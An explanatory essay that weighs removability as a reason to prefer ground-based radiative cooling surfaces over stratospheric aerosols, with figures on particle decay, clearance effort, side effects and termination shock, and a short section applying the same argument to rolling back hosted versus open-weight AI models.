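# Removability as a design criterion: does the case for removable climate cooling carry over to deployed AI systems?

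## Two ways to cool the planet, and the argument that one can be removed

Removability is the ability to stop an intervention and take out what was put in place. It matters most where nobody can fully test a technology before using it, because mistakes that people can undo do less harm than permanent ones. Climate engineering is one such technology. The Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, defines it in *Geoengineering the climate* (2009) as deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate system to moderate global warming. Some researchers would rather cool the planet with surfaces on the ground that shed heat into space than with reflective particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, partly because people could remove the surfaces if something went wrong.

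People who release artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar choice. They can keep a system somewhere they can switch it off or replace it, or release it in ways that leave lasting changes. If removability is a good reason to prefer one way of cooling the planet, it may also be a good reason to prefer one way of deploying AI. That depends on what removal would achieve, and there are enough numbers to check this in the climate case.

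### How the two methods work

The Earth gains energy from sunlight and loses it by radiating heat to space. When the two flows match, its temperature holds steady. Climate scientists measure these flows in watts per square metre, averaged over the whole planet, and call a change in the balance radiative forcing. According to the NASA figures used in *The Global Warming Potential of Geoengineering via Radiative Cooling* (Pirvaram, Leung and O'Brien, 2025), about 340.4 watts per square metre of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. The planet reflects about 99.9 and radiates 239.9 as infrared heat. The remaining 0.6 warms the planet, because greenhouse gases absorb outgoing infrared radiation and send part of it back down. There are two ways to close that gap without changing greenhouse gas levels, which are to reflect more sunlight or to let more heat escape.

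Most of the heat that the ground gives off doesn't reach space directly. Carbon dioxide, methane and other gases absorb it across much of the infrared spectrum, but they are nearly transparent to wavelengths between 8 and 13 micrometres. *Passive radiative cooling not such an off the wall idea* (Physics Today, 2025) explains that an object at about 27 °C radiates most strongly in that band. In NASA's figures, 40.1 of the 239.9 watts per square metre that Earth emits to space come straight from the surface through this window, and the atmosphere and clouds emit the rest.

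Passive radiative cooling uses the window. It relies on a surface that reflects sunlight and emits heat at the wavelengths that pass through the air, with no power supply. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A structural polymer for highly efficient all-day passive radiative cooling*, give the energy budget of such a surface:

net cooling power = heat radiated − heat absorbed from the atmosphere − sunlight absorbed − heat gained from the surrounding air

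The effect is easy to get at night, when there is no sunlight to absorb. Iranians once used it to make ice in shallow pools on nights when the air stayed above freezing. It is much harder to get by day, because full sunlight delivers up to 1,000 watts per square metre and a good surface sheds only about 100. A surface that absorbs a tenth of that sunlight therefore has no net cooling.

A Stanford University group overcame that obstacle in 2014. According to Scientific American's *The Supercool Materials That Send Heat to Space*, their stack of thin hafnium dioxide and glass layers stayed almost 5 °C cooler than the air under direct sun. Cheaper versions followed, including a plastic film containing tiny glass spheres, a sprayable paint and a chemically treated wood. The film that Wang and colleagues made is ordinary acrylic with pores of two sizes. It reflects 95% of sunlight and emits 98%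 as much heat in the window as a perfect emitter would. On a Shanghai rooftop it shed about 85 watts per square metre around midday. Du, Wu and Miao (2026), in *Passive radiative cooling materials for extreme weather*, put the current benchmark at about 93 to 117 watts under favourable clear skies. They also warn that hot, humid weather can stop a surface from cooling below air temperature, because water vapour partly closes the window.

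In stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft or other carriers would release small particles, or gases that turn into particles, into the lower stratosphere, where the particles would reflect some sunlight before it reached the ground. The usual candidate is sulphur dioxide, which oxidises to sulphuric acid and condenses into droplets. Large volcanic eruptions inject millions of tonnes of this gas and cool the Earth, as *Stratospheric aerosol injection can weaken the carbon dioxide greenhouse effect* describes. *Evaluating climate geoengineering proposals in the context of the Paris Agreement* lists other materials, including titanium dioxide, synthetic diamond and calcite, the main component of limestone. Calcite is non-toxic and might counteract some ozone loss, but scientists understand little about how it would behave in the stratosphere, and gaps like this make people want a way to reverse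 the intervention.

Neither method removes any greenhouse gas. The Royal Society wrote that sunlight-reflecting methods would set up an "artificial, approximate, and potentially delicate balance" between increased greenhouse gas and reduced sunlight, which someone might have to maintain for many centuries. Emitting surfaces have the same limitation, as Jeremy Munday, the engineer who is their most prominent advocate, concedes in Freethink's *Sending heat to space to reverse global warming*. He adds that such technologies do nothing to motivate a cut in fossil fuel use. The University of Maryland's *Munday's research aims to mitigate climate change through radiative cooling* (2019) presents the surfaces as a first step, to be followed by greater efforts to reduce reliance on fossil fuels.

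### Munday's proposal

Munday, then at the University of Maryland and now at the University of California, Davis, published the proposal in the journal *Joule* in 2019 under the title *Tackling Climate Change through Radiative Cooling*. The calculation is short. Munday takes the Earth to be absorbing about 1 watt per square metre more than it emits, somewhat above the NASA figure. The planet's surface measures about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the excess comes to about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ watts in all. If each square metre of cooling surface sheds 100 watts, then

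5.1 × 10¹⁴ W ÷ 100 W/m² ≈ 5 × 10¹² m²

or 5 trillion square metres. That is 1% of the Earth's surface and a little more than half the Sahara. Munday usually gives the requirement as 1 to 2%, which leaves some room for surfaces that perform worse. The estimated cost is 1.25 to 2.5 trillion dollars, at the upper end about 3% of what the world economy produces in a year. Spread over the area, it comes to between 25 and 50 cents per square metre. That may be a fair price for paint or thin film in very large quantities, but it leaves little for labour, cleaning or replacement.

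Munday called these "back-of-the-envelope calculations", and the area they require is their least plausible part. One per cent of the Earth's surface is about 3.4% of its land. Ron Zevenhoven and Martin Fält, who proposed radiative cooling as a form of climate engineering a year earlier in *Radiative cooling through the atmospheric window* (2018), put built-up areas at roughly 3% of the land. Coating every roof, street and car park in every city would therefore not be enough, and much of the surface would have to go on open ground. According to UC Davis' *Jeremy Munday on 'Superheroic' White Paint that May Cool the Earth*, one continuous area of that size would threaten wildlife and could disrupt weather patterns, so Munday prefers to scatter the surfaces around the world. Mark Lawrence, a climate scientist in Potsdam, told Scientific American that solar panels had not reached that level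 of cover after decades of development, and thought it impossible for a younger technology to get there in time to be useful.

Another difficulty is that the 100-watt figure measures the heat a panel sheds at about air temperature, not the planet's gain. That gain is the difference between what the panel sends to space and what the ground beneath it sent before. Pirvaram and colleagues estimate this difference directly and find that covering 1% of the Earth with the best material yet made would move the imbalance from a surplus of 0.6 watts per square metre to a deficit of 1.01, a change of 1.61. By this estimate, Munday's 1% would be more than enough to remove the surplus.

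By the same figures, about 99% of the gain comes from reflecting more sunlight, and the rest from emitting more heat. The Earth's surface already emits infrared about 95% as well as a perfect emitter, so replacing an average patch of it with a perfect surface would raise the heat leaving through the window only from 40.1 to about 42.2 watts per square metre. The sunlight reflected by that patch would rise from 22.9 to 186.2 watts per square metre. This calculation overstates the gain from reflection, because it assumes that all the sunlight reflected at the ground escapes through the atmosphere and that the patch replaced is average surface, which is mostly dark ocean. Deserts and pale roofs already reflect more, so covering them would gain less.

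Munday has described the idea as an alternative to blocking the Sun's heat: "can we just make Earth emit more?" This explains how a panel stays cooler than the air, but it misleads about the climate effect of a few million square kilometres of panels, which would cool the planet mainly by reflecting sunlight, as very good white paint does. The Royal Society's list of sunlight-reflecting methods already included white roofs and reflective covers for deserts, alongside particles in the stratosphere. Panels and stratospheric particles therefore differ a great deal in where the material sits and how it gets there, but much less in what they do to the planet's energy budget. Any case for preferring one on grounds of removability has to rest on the differences in location and delivery.

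### The argument, step by step

Munday grants that "unexpected effects will likely occur" if people deploy the surfaces across the globe, but argues that the structures "can be removed immediately if needed", whereas particulate matter dispersed into the atmosphere "can last for decades". Decades is an overestimate for sulphate in the stratosphere, most of which falls out within a couple of years. The contrast still holds in a weaker form, because nobody has a way to collect the particles before they fall out.

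Wang and colleagues are sometimes cited for the same point, but their claim is narrower. They write that seeding the stratosphere with reflective particles might pose "potentially dangerous threats to the Earth's basic climate operations", and they offer radiative cooling as a possible alternative. That claim concerns how bad the effects could be, not whether they would end once the seeding stopped, and the danger of an intervention doesn't determine how easily it can be undone. Freethink comes closer to Munday's point when it writes that it is not clear how to reverse an aerosol scheme.

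Written out in full, with the steps that Munday leaves unsaid, the argument runs as follows:

1. Any method of cooling the whole planet will probably have effects that nobody foresaw, and some of them may be harmful.
2. If harmful effects appear, people are better off with a method whose effects they can end quickly.
3. People can take surfaces on the ground away at once, and they cannot take particles out of the stratosphere.
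4. Taking the thing away ends its effects, and does no serious harm of its own.
5. If the need arises, the people in charge will in fact take it away.
6. Therefore, other things being equal, surfaces on the ground are preferable to particles in the stratosphere.

Munday asserts that surprises are likely and that surfaces can be removed while particles linger. Few people would dispute that ending harm quickly is better than ending it slowly. The case for a climate benefit depends mainly on two further assumptions: that removing the panels would end their effects without causing new ones, and that someone would remove them. Neither assumption follows from the panels being on the ground.

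The phrase "other things being equal" is also an important qualification, because removability is one merit to weigh against others. The Royal Society expected sunlight-reflecting methods to be relatively cheap and to act on the climate within a few years. A method that needs 5 million square kilometres of film may never reach the scale at which it could help, and a government that cared mainly about speed could accept everything above and still choose particles.

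Munday told Freethink that the surfaces can go up in small steps, roof by roof, and Yuan Yang, a materials scientist at Columbia University, thought the scheme viable for much the same reason. Small steps let people learn before they have committed much. That advantage would exist even if the panels could never be taken down, so it shouldn't be credited to removability. It is also limited. People can learn from a few thousand roofs whether a coating peels or raises winter heating bills, but not how covering 1% of the Earth's surface would affect rainfall. Munday acknowledges that side effect, and Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, an environmental scientist at the Central European University, told Scientific American it was likely to be a problem. Such effects appear only when so much has been installed that removing it would be a very large undertaking.

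### Taking a thing out and ending its effects

The Royal Society had already separated two ideas that Munday's sentence combines. It calls a method encapsulated if the method itself is modular and contained, as a machine that captures carbon dioxide from the air is. Methods that release material into the wider environment, such as sulphate particles, are not encapsulated. It uses reversibility to describe a method's consequences, meaning that a programme can be stopped and its effects will end within a short time. In its report's discussion of ethics, the Royal Society leans towards methods that are small in scale, familiar and reversible.

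Munday's panels are clearly encapsulated, and in that respect they fit the preference well, but encapsulation and reversibility are separate properties, and a method can have either without the other. Nobody can gather up a sulphate cloud, but it disperses on its own, and someone who counts two years as a short time could call the method reversible. A panel in a desert can be removed in an afternoon, but the plants and animals that lived there before it may take far longer to return. The definition gives no number for "short". A sensible reading would measure it against the speed of the harm, because two years is short for a gradual shift in the growing season but long for a failed monsoon.

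It helps, then, to break reversibility into four questions and ask them of any intervention.

Removability in the strict sense means that someone can take the intervention out. Whether anyone can is the only one of the four questions that Munday's sentence answers, and the answer can change with scale. One panel on one roof can be removed "immediately", but it is much less obvious that 5 trillion square metres of panels could be, spread across dozens of countries on buildings with millions of separate owners.

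Residue is any effect that remains after an intervention is removed. It includes physical leftovers, such as flakes of old coating in the soil, and the results of changes the intervention caused while it was running, such as a harvest lost to a shift in rainfall. The residue may be trivial after a short trial, but it tends to grow the longer a problem goes unnoticed.

Rebound is harm caused by the removal itself, because the intervention had been masking something or because something had come to depend on it. In the climate case, the intervention masks warming from greenhouse gases, and the rapid return of that warming is called termination shock. Pirvaram and colleagues raise this danger against sunlight-reflecting methods and then present their surfaces as a different kind of approach. But by their own figures, the surfaces work almost entirely by reflecting sunlight, so the objection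 applies to them as well. The faster a cooling method stops working, the faster the masked warming returns, so a method that people can remove "immediately" is in this one respect worse than a method that fades.

Even when removal is possible, investment, habit and interests can build up and make it unlikely, which is called lock-in. A shopkeeper in Sacramento whose electricity bills fell by about 15% after a utility installed cooling panels and new lights has a reason to keep the panels, whatever climate scientists may later find out about rainfall in another country. If panels were installed on roofs around the world, their local benefits could keep them in use despite good evidence of harm spread thinly across distant places. Particles in the stratosphere carry a different risk. A few governments would probably run the programme, so fewer people would have to agree to stop it, but any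 one of them might refuse.

The four questions do not reduce to a single score, because an intervention can do well on the first and badly on the third. Cooling surfaces would be in roughly that position if they ever reached the scale Munday has in mind. At small scale they do well on nearly all four questions but do very little for the global climate.

### The same argument for AI

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its provider's computers and is used over a network. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can copy and run it.

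The resemblance to the two cooling methods is easy to see. A hosted model stays in one organisation's hands, as a panel stays on its roof, and the provider can carry out a rollback, which means replacing a deployed system with an earlier version or with none. The parameters of an open-weight model, once published, spread to machines that the developer does not control and often does not know about. With the unsaid steps included as before, the argument becomes:

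1. A widely used AI system will probably have effects that its developer did not foresee, and some of them may be harmful.
2. If harmful effects appear, people are better off with a deployment whose effects they can end quickly.
3. A provider can withdraw a hosted model, and nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight one.
4. Withdrawing the model ends its effects, and does no serious harm of its own.
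5. If the need arises, the provider will in fact withdraw it.
6. Therefore, other things being equal, deployments that someone can roll back cleanly are preferable to those that leave lasting changes.

The claim about withdrawal is, if anything, stronger for open-weight AI models than for the climate technology that Munday warned against. Particles fall out of the stratosphere even if nobody acts, whereas a copied model file does not decay, and anyone who wants to keep the model running can make another copy.

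The steps about what follows a withdrawal are as open to question here as they were for the panels. Software that a model wrote keeps running after the model is withdrawn. A hospital or tax office that has reorganised its work around a hosted model may be in serious trouble when the provider switches it off, whereas one that runs its own copy of an open-weight model would be unaffected. The provider that would have to decide on a withdrawal usually earns money from leaving the model on.

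## How long each cooling method lasts after it is stopped

Munday says that people can remove the surfaces immediately, while the particles can last for decades. Munday exaggerates both claims, because clearing 5 million square kilometres of surfaces would take too much labour to be immediate, and the particles decay sooner than that.

### How particles leave the stratosphere

Sulphur dioxide takes about a month to turn into droplets of sulphuric acid, which grow by collecting more acid vapour and by merging when they collide. *World Climate Research Programme lighthouse activity* (Haywood, Boucher and colleagues, 2025) describes how some droplets then sink under their own weight, while others leave with air that descends into the weather layer below. Clouds and rain in that layer remove the droplets within days or weeks.

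How long a droplet stays up depends heavily on its size. Droplets about half a micrometre across reflect sunlight efficiently and are small enough to stay aloft for several years, according to *Efficacy assessment of stratospheric aerosol scrubbing as a counter climate intervention strategy* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2026). Larger droplets reflect less sunlight, absorb more of the heat leaving the Earth, and fall faster, so droplet growth both weakens and shortens the cooling.

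The best evidence on timing comes from 1991, when Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines and Cerro Hudson in Chile put 10 to 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. After a large eruption, the stratosphere's optical depth, a measure of how much light it scatters or absorbs, jumps and then decays exponentially. The cooling from the 1991 eruptions peaked at 0.3 to 0.5 °C in mid-1992 and faded within a few years.

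In exponential decay, the layer loses the same fraction of what is left in every month. If τ is the e-folding time, in which the layer shrinks to about 37% of its starting size, then

fraction remaining after time t = e^(−t/τ)

The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) gives a typical e-folding time of about one year for the particles, and elsewhere a range of one to two years. The value depends on the height and latitude of the release. With an e-folding time of one year, 92% of the particles remain aloft after a month, half after about eight months, 14% after two years and 5% after three. With an e-folding time of two years, each stage takes twice as long, but less than 1% of the particles would remain after a decade.

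Unlike an eruption, a cooling programme would keep adding material. Jones and colleagues simulated both cases. Sulphate from a single two-month release had an e-folding time of 15.4 months. When they released 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide every year for 20 years, roughly one Pinatubo annually, the average lifetime was only 0.97 years, probably because fresh acid kept condensing on old droplets, which reached 0.7 to 0.9 micrometres across. The layer levelled off at 11.6 million tonnes, measured as sulphur dioxide, which is the yearly supply multiplied by the lifetime (12 × 0.97). An operator would have to replace roughly the whole layer every year, and after a halt it would probably fade a little faster than the cloud from an eruption.

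### What does last for decades

The climate takes longer to respond than the particles take to fall. The Royal Society expects the climate to return, within one to two decades of a halt, to roughly the course it would have followed without intervention. The oceans cause the delay, because their upper layers take years to warm and their depths take centuries.

The same briefing also reports that, in models, temperature completes about half of its full response to a lasting change in forcing in 10 years and only about two-thirds in 100. This is compatible with the earlier estimate because a programme that had run for a few decades would have produced mainly the quick part of its cooling, which is also the first to disappear.

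The oceans would take about the same time to warm after either cooling method stopped, even if every reflective surface on Earth vanished overnight. The particles add a year or two, which is small compared with this shared delay.

The commitment to keep cooling could last longer still. About 40% of a pulse of carbon dioxide leaves the air within 20 years and another 20% within a century, but a fifth is still there after 1,000 years. Anyone masking its warming with particles that last a year would have to keep replacing them for many decades, perhaps centuries. "Decades" is therefore a fair description of how long people might need an aerosol programme, but not of how long its particles would stay in the air. Nobody could know at the start how long the programme would need to run, because that would depend on future emissions, how much carbon dioxide people removed, and how sensitive the climate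 proved to be. Cooling with surfaces would require the same commitment, with repairs and replacement instead of flights.

The particles' own lifetime matters most for harms that respond quickly, such as changes in rainfall. Rainfall can adjust within days to months of a change in forcing, before the oceans adjust. Suppose a government blames a failed Indian monsoon on the particles and stops the flights at the beginning of October. When the next monsoon is due in June, about half the particles will still be in the stratosphere, or about 72% if the e-folding time is two years. Farmers could face a second bad season after everyone had agreed to stop, and an operator could do little to prevent it without a way to bring the particles down early.

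### Removing the particles on purpose

Researchers call attempts to undo someone's climate intervention counter-geoengineering. In 2018 Andy Parker, Joshua Horton and David Keith described two methods. People could release short-lived greenhouse gases to offset the cooling, or add a substance to the stratosphere that makes the particles grow and fall. Jones and colleagues ran the first detailed model test of the second method, using coarse calcite particles. Acid vapour condenses on the calcite instead of feeding small, reflective droplets, and the heavier mixed particles sink.

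The simulations used a global atmosphere model from the UK with sea temperatures fixed to past observations. The short runs simulated the release of 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide over two months above the Equator, at a height of 18 to 22 kilometres, together with an equal mass of calcite in particles half a micrometre across. Averaged over five runs, the calcite cut the layer's optical depth at six months by 33% (range 29 to 40%) and shortened the sulphate's e-folding time from 15.4 months to 10.2. The differences in optical depth only became significant around the sixth month.

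The 20-year runs released 6 million tonnes of calcite a year alongside 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Optical depth fell by 31%, and radiative forcing went from −3.3 to −2.3 watts per square metre, where negative means cooling. Calcite therefore cancelled a little under a third of the cooling effect while the injections continued.

The result depended heavily on the size of the calcite particles and on when and where they were released. Particles of 0.3 micrometres increased the layer's optical thickness by 23%, because particles of that size reflect light well themselves. Particles of 0.7 micrometres reduced it by 28%, while those of 1 or 5 micrometres fell too quickly to have a noticeable effect. In one matched pair of short runs, waiting a month before releasing the calcite lowered the reduction from 39% to 26%. Releasing it on the opposite side of the world reduced the thickness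 by only 12% in a short run, but by 24% in a long one.

The important case for Munday's argument is a mature, global layer after injections have stopped, which Jones and colleagues did not test. There is reason to expect calcite to work less well there. In their simulations it worked mainly by giving fresh acid vapour somewhere to condense, and the supply of fresh vapour runs out within a few months of the last flight. After that, the calcite would have to collide with existing droplets, which is less effective. Even if it shortened the lifetime by as much as it did in the 20-year runs, from 0.97 years to 0.65, the time for half the particles to leave would fall only from about eight months to five and a half, and 88% would remain after one month.

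Spreading 2.5 million tonnes of calcite a month, the rate in the short runs, would take about 100,000 flights a month and 1,100 purpose-built aircraft, more than FedEx or UPS operates. The slower rate in the 20-year runs would need about 220 aircraft. An aerosol programme would already own aircraft that could carry calcite if fitted with different nozzles, but an operator who controls the aircraft can also ground them. Calcite would be more useful to a rival government that wanted to weaken a programme it couldn't stop. Game-theory studies suggest that this threat might discourage countries from starting a programme alone, though it might also make conflict between them more likely.

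These figures all come from one model with simplified chemistry and no response from the ozone layer, and each 20-year case rests on a single run. Jones and colleagues think the simplifications may understate how well calcite works. For now, the claim that people cannot take particles out of the stratosphere needs only a small correction. People may be able to make the particles fall faster, but no tested method removes them all.

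### Clearing 5 million square kilometres

Removing all of Munday's surfaces in one year would require clearing about 13,700 square kilometres a day, nearly nine times the area of Greater London. At 500 square metres per worker per day, that would take about 27 million workers. The assumed rate may be too high for coated roofs and too low for loose sheets in a desert.

The table shows how much of each method would remain at various times after a decision to stop. It assumes that the particles have an e-folding time of one year, and that workers start clearing the surfaces at once and continue at a steady rate.

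| Time after the decision | Particles | Surfaces, cleared in 1 year | Surfaces, cleared in 3 years | Surfaces, cleared in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 8 months | 51% | 33% | 78% | 93% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0% | 67% | 90% |
| 2 years | 14% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 3 years | 5% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

A clearance that takes a year removes no more material than gravity does in the first month, but its total is higher later. A clearance that takes three years has a lower total than gravity until close to the end.

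The total amount of leftover cooling gives a single figure for comparison. Particles that decay with an e-folding time τ produce, over their whole decline, as much cooling as the full layer would in a further period τ, because the area under the curve e^(−t/τ) is τ. Surfaces that workers clear at a steady rate over a period T produce T/2. Surfaces therefore leave less behind only if

T < 2τ

which means finishing within two years if the particles' e-folding time is one year, and within four if it is two. A two-year clearance would still have to cover about 6,850 square kilometres a day.

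Darkening these surfaces may be a quicker way to end most of the cooling than removing them, since nearly all of their climate effect comes from reflected sunlight. A crew could spray dark paint on a roof or spread soil over a sheet in the desert. A surface that switches between reflecting and absorbing would be better still, and some researchers have suggested one as a way to avoid chilling buildings in winter. With remote control, such a surface could come close to Munday's "immediately". But it would be more complicated than the film or paint that 25 to 50 cents per square metre might buy, and millions of owners would still have to switch it.

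Ownership also slows removal. A state can probably install surfaces on its own territory without asking anyone else, which makes it easy to begin but means that no central operator could order them all removed. Officials would need access to private roofs and farmland under each participating country's laws, and each country would have to fund the work. At one dollar per square metre, removal would cost 5 trillion dollars, twice Munday's upper estimate for the entire project.

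A solid acrylic film a tenth of a millimetre thick, covering 1% of the Earth, would weigh about 600 million tonnes, and a porous one perhaps half as much. The world makes a few hundred million tonnes of plastic a year, so removing the film would quickly turn roughly a year's output into waste. By comparison, the whole aerosol layer in Jones and colleagues' 20-year simulation weighed 11.6 million tonnes and had about twice the forcing that Pirvaram and colleagues calculate for surfaces on 1% of the Earth. Workers can't peel paint off a roof, so they would more likely paint over it. In 2025, Pirvaram and colleagues noted that nobody had thoroughly investigated the environmental effects of cooling materials from manufacture to disposal.

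Durability also works against easy removal. Buyers want a surface that stays white as long as possible because each replacement costs money, but a longer-lasting surface also keeps cooling for longer if nobody removes it. If the material wears out in 20 years and installations were spread evenly over the previous 20, half the area would still be working ten years after people stopped replacing it.

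*Radiative covering and building technologies/ Passive daytime radiative cooling*, an undated entry in an online database of climate interventions, gives the surfaces the lowest score for ease of reversal, "Impossible or very difficult to reverse". This is a much more pessimistic assessment than Munday's. The entry gives no reasons for the score, so it deserves little weight, and it is plainly too pessimistic for a single building. The entry also rates the technology's global potential as too small to detect, which is consistent with the Royal Society's view that surface methods cover too little area to cool the planet much and are better suited to cooling cities.

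### Side effects that outlast the cooling

Ozone loss is the best-studied slow side effect of stratospheric particles. Sulphate droplets provide a surface on which chlorine and related chemicals destroy ozone, and they also warm the stratosphere, which changes its chemistry and winds. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, and about 300 is typical. Haywood, Tilmes and colleagues (2022), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection and its potential effect on the stratospheric ozone layer*, estimate that enough particles to cool the planet by 0.5 °C between 2020 and 2040 would remove about 58 units from October ozone over Antarctica, give or take 20. Cooling by 0.2 °C would remove about 17.

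If the programme kept growing through the century to hold back strong warming, it would delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by 25 to 50 years. This is the aerosol figure closest to Munday's "decades", but it describes a programme that never stops. After a halt, most of the extra ozone loss should fade over a few years, as the droplets that provide a surface for the harmful reactions leave. One model of a temporary programme, which winds down as greenhouse gas levels fall, shows no significant ozone loss by 2100. Some of the harm would outlast the ozone loss, since extra ultraviolet light can cause cancers that appear many years later.

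Everything that aircraft release eventually comes back down. In the 20-year simulations, sulphuric acid fell most heavily around the Equator and in parts of the middle latitudes such as the Himalayas. Calcite would also leave deposits. Stopping the flights would end new deposits within a few years, but would not remove acid already in soils and lakes.

A cooling surface laid over open land keeps light and rain from whatever lived there, and the vehicles that remove it may damage the soil further. Surfaces on existing roofs avoid this problem, which is one reason to put them on buildings first. But cities are too small for the whole scheme, so expanding it would mean covering open land, which is harder to restore.

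Changes in rainfall are a bigger worry, and they could affect people far from any panel. Pirvaram and colleagues calculate a global average change of 1.61 watts per square metre. All of it takes place on the 1% of the Earth's surface that is covered, where it comes to about 161 watts per square metre. Their calculation uses a global energy budget without winds or clouds, so it can't show how such concentrated cooling would affect the weather.

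The Royal Society's briefing describes a roughly comparable proposal, marine cloud brightening, which would spray sea salt into low clouds so that they reflect more sunlight. This would also concentrate cooling in a few regions. In models, brightening clouds over the eastern Pacific can greatly increase monsoon rain in India, and brightening them over the eastern Atlantic can greatly reduce monsoon rain in South America. Spreading the brightening more evenly may avoid such changes, which supports Munday's preference for scattered surfaces.

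Even if the panels were scattered, they would cool only the land, unlike clouds at sea. Monsoons depend partly on land being warmer than the ocean, so the panels would tend to weaken monsoon rain, although it would take a climate model to estimate by how much. The Indian and West African monsoons bring about 80% of their regions' annual rain, so even a small change could do serious damage.

Particles carry a similar danger. Models generally show them weakening the monsoons, though a well-coordinated release may leave Indian rainfall almost unchanged. With both methods, rainfall should start to recover soon after the cooling material is gone. The methods differ in how quickly the material can go, and for surfaces that depends on how much has to be cleared.

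### What is left of the contrast

Reflective surfaces still have an advantage in small trials because they can be confined to one place. A town can coat a hundred roofs, observe the effects for two summers, and strip or repaint the roofs in a few weeks if residents object. But stratospheric winds spread particles across a hemisphere within a few months, so no operator could limit them to places that had agreed to take part.

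However, a small release of particles would also leave little behind. The Raikoke volcano in the northern Pacific put about 1.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the lowest part of the stratosphere in 2019, and scientists struggle to find any cooling from eruptions of that size. A test much smaller than Raikoke would have no measurable effect on the climate, and its particles would clear on their own. A patch of roofs is better mainly because the people who bear its risks can refuse them and because its local effects are large enough to study.

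Surfaces can also be removed locally. If panels in one valley harmed its farms, their owners could remove them without touching panels on another continent. An aerosol operator can adjust the latitude and season of injection, but can't clear the sky above a single country. The advantage of local removal holds at any scale if the harm comes from nearby surfaces, but it helps much less with a change in rainfall caused by all the surfaces together.

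For harms of that kind, recognising the problem may take longer than ending it. The Royal Society's briefing shows four simulations of temperature in Beijing with identical greenhouse gas emissions and identical aerosol injections beginning in the mid-2030s, differing only in the natural variability of the climate. In the first ten years of injection, one shows renewed warming, another continued warming, a third a stable temperature and the fourth a recovery. An observer in Beijing would experience only one of these outcomes and could easily misjudge whether the programme was working. Regional rainfall varies even more, and it could take decades to detect an effect on temperature with confidence. If it takes 20 years to establish that a method is doing harm, it matters less whether ending it takes one year or two.

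If nobody acts, particles have the advantage because they disappear on their own. An operator that goes bankrupt, loses a war or loses interest will stop flying, and about 95% of its particles will be gone in three years. Surfaces left by a bankrupt owner will keep reflecting sunlight until they wear out or get dirty, or until somebody pays to remove them.

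## What happens to the climate when the cooling stops

Stopping a cooling programme would end its side effects but bring back the warming it had been masking. Greenhouse gases can keep building up while the programme runs, which widens the gap between the actual temperature and the one those gases would otherwise produce. After a sudden halt, most of the warming that would have arrived over many decades without the programme would arrive in one or two. This rapid warming, known as termination shock, is dangerous because crops, forests and cities would have much less time to adapt.

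### How fast the heat returns

Suddenly removing a layer that reflects sunlight affects the Earth's energy balance much as suddenly adding greenhouse gas would. Caldeira and Myhrvold (2013), in *Projections of the pace of warming following an abrupt increase*, compared 20 climate models in which carbon dioxide quadrupled overnight. In the median model, 54% of the eventual warming occurred within 10 years (range 38 to 61%) and 71% within 100 years (range 60 to 86%). About 23% of the warming belonged to a fast part of the response with an e-folding time of eight months, probably because land heats quickly. As a rule of thumb, about a quarter of the eventual warming occurs within a year.

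A simple curve reproduces these medians, where t is the time in years:

R(t) = 0.23(1 − e^(−t/0.68)) + 0.365(1 − e^(−t/6)) + 0.405(1 − e^(−t/300))

R(t) is the fraction of the final temperature change that has happened by time t. The first term is the fast part that Caldeira and Myhrvold found, and the other two make the curve pass through the medians they reported at 10 and 100 years.

On this curve, a temporary programme would lose most of its cooling quickly. After 50 years of constant forcing, it has produced R(50), or about 66% of the cooling it would eventually reach if the forcing continued. Ten years after a halt, R(60) − R(10), or about 13%, remains. The programme therefore loses about four fifths of the cooling it had achieved within the first decade, which fits the Royal Society's estimate of one to two decades for the whole return.

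### When a halt becomes a shock

In the standard analysis, *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018), Parker and Irvine argue that a termination shock requires substantial cooling that stops suddenly and stays off for many months or longer.

Parker and Irvine judge how much cooling is substantial by the rate of warming that a halt would cause. The rate of warming peaks at about 0.2 °C per decade in the most optimistic of the standard emissions scenarios and about 0.5 °C per decade in the most pessimistic. They adopt an earlier proposal that a halt should add no more than 0.2 °C per decade to whatever warming greenhouse gases are causing at the time. Since about half the response to a halt arrives in the first decade, a programme could mask up to 0.4 °C and stop overnight without exceeding that limit. But if a younger programme lost four fifths of its cooling in ten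 years, it could mask only about 0.25 °C. Parker and Irvine give the threshold only as "a few tenths" of a degree, which covers both figures.

They suggest that scientists could study a global programme below this threshold and safely switch it off if they found something unacceptable. But natural variability hides small effects, as in the Beijing simulations, so a programme small enough to stop safely may be too small for scientists to detect the harms that would justify stopping it.

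A short interruption matters much less. Because the particles fade slowly and the oceans warm slowly, Parker and Irvine estimate that operators would have several months to restart before temperatures rose appreciably. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026) cites a simulation in which a large programme stopped for a year, lost about 20% of its cooling, and then recovered quickly.

Operators could also end a large programme without a shock by winding it down slowly. Removing 1 °C of cooling takes 50 years at 0.2 °C per decade. It takes 20 years at 0.5 °C per decade, but Parker and Irvine note that most researchers consider that rate dangerously fast. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026), a modelling study, classes a five-year reduction of its interventions to zero as a rapid cessation.

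### What models show after an abrupt halt

The Royal Society describes a set of simulations in which four climate models each ran the same scenario three times. Greenhouse gas emissions were moderate, and operators released 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year over the Equator from 2020 until 2070, then stopped abruptly. Temperatures on land and at sea rose quickly towards the levels they would have reached without the releases.

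Ecologists used these runs to work out how fast species would have to move to stay in the temperatures they are used to. The calculation is a division:

speed in km per year = warming in °C per year ÷ temperature difference in °C per km

If a place warms by 0.05 °C a year, and the temperature falls by 0.005 °C with each kilometre towards the pole, a species there has to move 10 kilometres a year to stay in the same climate. In the decade after the halt, the median speed needed was 10.4 kilometres a year on land, more than four times the recent speed, and 12.8 at sea, more than six times the recent speed. SRM360 puts the speed after a halt at almost three times that under moderate warming without any programme. Animals have recently been shifting their ranges by an average of about 1.7 kilometres a year. The effect is worst in the tropics, because temperature there changes so little with distance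 that even modest warming moves a given climate a long way.

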